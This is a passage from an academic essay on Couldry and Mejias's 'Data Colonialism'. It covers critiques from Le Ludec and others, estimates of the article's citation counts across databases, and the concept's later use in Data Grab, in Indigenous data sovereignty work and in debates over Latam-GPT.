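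Couldry and Mejias's 2021 survey came out before Gray's article and the chapter, but it partly answers their objections. Couldry and Mejias discuss Simone Browne's history of the surveillance of Black people, from colonial New York to modern biometrics, and place "epistemic violence", the treatment of one group's way of knowing as the only rational one, at the centre of colonialism. On race, they side with writers who think that colonisers wanted wealth and used racism to justify taking it. According to García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo, Gray thinks that some people and places look easier to take from in the first place. If so, a theory that starts with the taking leaves out why they looked that way.

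Couldry and Mejias also fail to discuss who suffers most. They write in the article only that the division between North and South no longer matters in the same way. They later corrected this. In the survey they call the consequences "particularly malign" where data extraction meets the legacy of historical colonialism, and in the interview with Numerico they say that colonialism's traditional victims feel the harm more acutely.

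In *Digital Labor Studies Go Global*, Casilli (2017) thought talk of colonialism had "shock value" but doubted it helped to analyse how countries depend on one another. He preferred "coloniality", and looked at who does the work. In one study of 60,000 transactions on the freelance platform oDesk, most buyers were in countries such as the United States and Britain, while most sellers were in India and the Philippines.

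Clément Le Ludec makes a similar argument in the 2024 chapter, using evidence from Madagascar, where workers prepare data for French AI companies. His team interviewed 147 workers, managers and directors at ten firms and surveyed 296 workers, who usually earned between 96 and 126 euros a month. Most speak fluent French, learned at school, online or in classes at the Institut Français, and Le Ludec counts this among the "colonial skills" the industry needs. French entrepreneurs own 26 of the 48 companies that sell digital services from the country's tax-free zones, and Malagasy citizens own nine. Le Ludec thinks it is a mistake to equate these workers with people who post pictures on Instagram, and prefers the terms "data extractivism" or "digital coloniality".

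Benedetta Brevini, another contributor, would keep "data colonialism" but extend it to include land. Digital devices need minerals, and many of the mines are in indigenous territories, where mining can force people from their homes. Couldry and Mejias mention environmental costs only in passing in 2021, so the omission remains, but they could repair it without changing the theory much.

Le Ludec's objection is harder to accommodate. Couldry and Mejias could accept every fact about Madagascar and still want one name for everything, because they hope it will give people worldwide a common cause. The disagreement is about whether the name is politically useful. It might well unite a trucker and an Instagram user, who can both object to being watched. The workers in Madagascar presumably care more about their pay, and a campaign to collect less data could put them out of work.

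## How widely the article has been cited and used

Scholars have probably cited "Data Colonialism" several hundred times by the strictest databases' counts, and Google Scholar's total is almost certainly higher. A more exact figure is hard to give because each database counts differently and this article is unusually easy to miscount.

### Counting the citations

Citation totals can differ several-fold between databases. Özkent (2022), in *Social media usage to share information in communication journals*, looked up 572 articles that ten leading communication journals had published in 2018. In January 2021 Google Scholar showed 21,242 citations to them, and Web of Science only 5,874. Google Scholar includes theses, reports and drafts, while Web of Science and Scopus cover selected journals and books. Crossref depends on the reference lists that publishers send it. *Television & New Media*,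 which published "Data Colonialism", was not one of Özkent's ten journals, but its articles presumably show a similar gap.

The website Rankless, which uses data from the open research database OpenAlex, counts citations more strictly, including only those from papers that have themselves been cited. In late 2025, its profile *Ulises A. Mejias* listed 14 papers and about 1,100 citations. That total covers all his work in the database, so the article's own count on this measure must be lower.

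Couldry's total is less useful because he has published so much else. It also varies between versions of his Rankless profile, *Nick Couldry*. The 2026 version lists 116 papers and 5,900 citations, while an alternative version dated 2025 lists 104 papers and 4,500 citations. Some of the difference is surely due to new papers and citations, but Rankless also warns that OpenAlex has incomplete records and sometimes confuses authors, which could account for some of the twelve extra papers.

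Rankless's profile of *Television & New Media* lists Couldry and Mejias first among the journal's "most active scholars", ahead of Mark Andrejevic, José van Dijck and Christian Fuchs. Paola Ricaurte, who wrote for the same special issue, is fourth. The page doesn't explain the order, but it probably reflects citations rather than number of articles, since Mejias has only 14 papers across all journals. If so, "Data Colonialism" is very likely the most cited of the journal's 940 papers, which have about 12,100 citations in total. The page's figures may be unreliable, however, because it dates the journal's activity from 1950, although the journal only reached its twentieth volume in 2019.

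### How it compares with better-known works

In *Mapeando la datificación*, Becerra, Mezzadra and Gambino (2025) studied 904 English-language journal articles about datafication, which they found by searching Scopus in December 2023 for "datafication" or "datafied" in the title, abstract or keywords. One of their lists ranks the most cited of these articles. Van Dijck's "Datafication, dataism and dataveillance" (2014) leads with 999 citations, and Milan and Treré's introduction to the special issue just makes the list with 174.

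Couldry and Mejias's article is missing from this list because neither search word appears in its title, abstract or keywords. The search would have missed it however many people had cited it.

A second list is fairer because it ranks the works that the 904 articles cite, whatever words those works use. Van Dijck's article is first again, with 120 references, followed by Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* with 98. Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* is tenth with 45. "Data Colonialism" is not on this list either, which suggests that it had no more than 45 references.

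Among people who write about datafication, "Data Colonialism" was less of a standard reference than Zuboff's book, and probably a little less of one than Jathan Sadowski's article "When data is capital", which has 51 references and also compares the taking of data to land grabs and mining. The recent date of "Data Colonialism" explains only part of this, because the other two works also came out in 2019.

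Even with a maximum of 45 references in the 904 articles, "Data Colonialism" could have a large total number of citations. Sadowski's article had 409 citations in Scopus and 51 references in the 904 articles, or about an eighth as many, and the proportion for van Dijck's article is almost the same. At that rate, 45 references would correspond to roughly 360 Scopus citations by the end of 2023. This estimate is rough, and it would be too low if many of Couldry and Mejias's readers write about colonialism or capitalism without using the word "datafication".

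Becerra and colleagues also warn that the second list may contain errors, because they used a program called AnyStyle to split each reference into its parts, such as author and title, and the references varied in format and quality. Such a program could easily make mistakes with "Data Colonialism". The London School of Economics lists it under 2018, alongside two 2019 articles by Couldry and Mejias on closely related subjects, "Datafication" and "Making data colonialism liveable". They republished it in 2022 in the French journal *Questions de communication*, with new page numbers and a new digital identifier. A database may count citations of the two versions together or separately.

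Scholars add to the confusion with inconsistent citations. Becerra and colleagues themselves cite page 2 of the 2019 article, although the printed version starts on page 336. A French survey, Millerand, Millette and Delias's *Les études critiques sur les données*, cites page 336 but dates the article 2018. Readers can tell that both citations refer to the same work, but software may treat them as different works.

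### What citing authors take from it

Millerand and colleagues cite the article for a definition, as many of the works that cite it probably do. Their subject is critical data studies, a field that rejects the idea that data are raw, neutral facts. In a paragraph on the field's theories, they quote Couldry and Mejias's statement that data colonialism "normalizes the exploitation of human beings through data", and then move on to political economy. The quotation is on the first of the article's fourteen pages, so a writer could use it without reading the rest.

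They report the idea accurately. They describe it as the digital giants' extension of the colonial empires' extractive logic, and place it beside Zuboff's surveillance capitalism and Cédric Durand's "techno-feudalism". They rely on other writers, including Casilli, to discuss inequality between the global North and South. This keeps Couldry and Mejias's claim, which is about people everywhere, separate from the looser claim that rich countries exploit poor ones through technology.

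They trace the field's name to a 2014 article by Craig Dalton and Jim Thatcher, but cite Couldry and Mejias for "data colonialism", a term Thatcher had used earlier. By their count, publications using the field's name rose from about fifteen in 2016 to about sixty in 2022. "Data Colonialism" came out during this growth, so some of its citations are due to its timing.

Becerra and colleagues come closer to confusing the two claims. They introduce data colonialism as a "geopolitical" view of datafication, which suggests a conflict between countries. But in the sentence they quote, Couldry and Mejias say that the new appropriation works at every point in space where people or things are connected, which is almost the opposite of a claim about geography. Becerra and colleagues' own results do have a geopolitical side. Everyone on their list of most-used references comes from the United States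 or Europe, and Brazil and South Africa are the only countries of the global South they single out among the main producers of research.

Writers on Indigenous data have a more direct reason to speak of colonialism, because many Indigenous peoples lost land to settlers, and states and researchers have long collected information about them without asking. *In Consideration of Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (2023) has the subtitle "Data Mining as a Colonial Practice" and cites Couldry and Mejias more than once. Indigenous data sovereignty is the right of Indigenous peoples to govern data about themselves, their lands and their cultures. The word "colonial" needs much less defence for these peoples than for somebody using a restaurant app, and a writer could use it even while rejecting all of Couldry and Mejias's general theory.

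This literature also offers at least the beginning of a test for acceptable data collection, which the article lacks. *In Consideration of Indigenous Data Sovereignty* cites two sets of rules for managing data. Under the FAIR principles of 2016, researchers should make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable, which helps science but also makes data easier for outsiders to take. The CARE principles, published in 2020, add collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics, which let a people decide as a group who may use its data and for what. This test depends on there being a recognised people who can decide, and Facebook's users are not such a group.

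Other scholars cite the concept mainly to argue with it, as Le Ludec and the other contributors to *Critiques of Data Colonialism* do. Databases count these citations the same as endorsements.

### From an article to a campaign

Couldry and Mejias have worked hard to reach readers outside media studies. Biennale Warszawa (2022), a cultural institution in Warsaw, published a Polish translation of their 2021 survey of the field. They also helped found Tierra Común, whose website appears in English, Spanish and Portuguese. The London School of Economics, in *Professor Nick Couldry*, says the network aims to encourage contact with and among Latin American scholars and activists interested in data colonialism. This partly addresses the complaint that theories of the South come from universities in the North, although the network's central theory still comes from London and Oswego.

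Their second book together for a wide audience, *Data Grab*, came out in 2024. It makes a similar argument to the article's on a grander scale. According to the UCI School of Humanities' summary, the book presents data colonialism as the start of a new phase in human history that rivals the emergence of historical colonialism in importance. It also contrasts a social order based on appropriating natural resources or labour with one based on appropriating human life through data. This contrast was easier to maintain when the typical case was a social media feed. AI systems need minerals, electricity and people to label data, so their critics can hardly treat resources and labour as belonging to the older kind of colonialism.

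The subtitle of *Data Grab* changed before publication. A footnote in *Resisting Data Colonialism* (2023), a collective book to which Couldry contributed a chapter with Gabriel Pereira, gives the title as "Data Grab: the New Colonialism and how to Resist It". The published subtitle is "The New Colonialism of Big Tech and How to Fight Back". Naming Big Tech makes the enemy clear to people browsing in a bookshop, but it also narrows the argument by leaving out other companies, such as a haulage company that puts cameras in its cabs.

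Reviews appeared in publications with quite different readers. Mavrlja (2024), in *Mejias and Couldry's Data Grab*, reviewed the book for the academic journal *Surveillance & Society*, and Arun (2025), in *'Data Colonialism' and the Political Economy of Big Tech*, reviewed it for Lawfare, which mainly covers law and national security. Penguin's author page, *Nick Couldry*, quotes the AI researcher Timnit Gebru as wishing the book had been required reading when she was a graduate student. Publishers print only praise, so this is weak evidence of influence on computer science, but it shows that the idea had reached a prominent critic within the field.

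Couldry and Mejias have also begun to write more about governments. The article is mainly about profit, but *Resisting Data Colonialism* refers to tracking for the benefit of "commercial and governmental elites". *Data colonialism comes home to the US* (February 2025) applies the concept to developments in the American government. The wider definition covers China and border databases better than the original, but it weakens the link to the article's account of capitalism, because a government can take data without selling it or using it to make anything.

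The title of that post is also a little surprising, because it describes data colonialism as coming home to the United States, while the article counts Americans among its subjects from the beginning.

### Generative AI and Latam-GPT

Mejias has applied the idea to generative AI, which produces text or images after training on huge amounts of existing material. One of his examples is Latam-GPT, a project to build an open, collaborative AI model for Latin America and the Caribbean. BBC Mundo interviewed him about the project before the model's planned launch in June 2025. In a post about the interview, Mejias (2025) wrote that such projects "don't do enough to challenge the extractivist and capitalist premises of GenAI".

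Data colonialism and digital colonialism lead to different advice here. Kwet argues that the problem is American companies' ownership of the technology, so on his view a model that Latin Americans build and share is at least part of the solution. Mejias thinks a change of owner isn't enough, because the model may still depend on treating what people write and make as free to take. He applies the article's own claim rather than the looser one, which would have given him a reason to welcome the project.

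It is less clear what Latam-GPT could do to satisfy Mejias. The project is open and has no obvious plan to profit from its data, so it fits the article's definition of data colonialism poorly. Mejias doesn't quite accuse it of that, but he objects to premises it shares with commercial AI. Any language model needs a large body of text, though, and without a test for acceptable collection, the builders can't tell whether they should ask permission, pay the writers, leave some communities out or not build the model at all. Meanwhile, people in the region will keep using American and Chinese models, over which they have even less control.

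Mejias continued to make the case in 2026. re:publica, a Berlin conference on digital society, listed him for its meeting that May, and his biography there describes Tierra Común as working towards "the decolonization of data". Millerand and colleagues also list a handbook of critical data studies, due in 2026, that Mejias edited with Jasmine McNealy and Milagros Miceli. Miceli studies the workers who prepare data for AI, and Le Ludec thought the theory of data colonialism served these workers badly.
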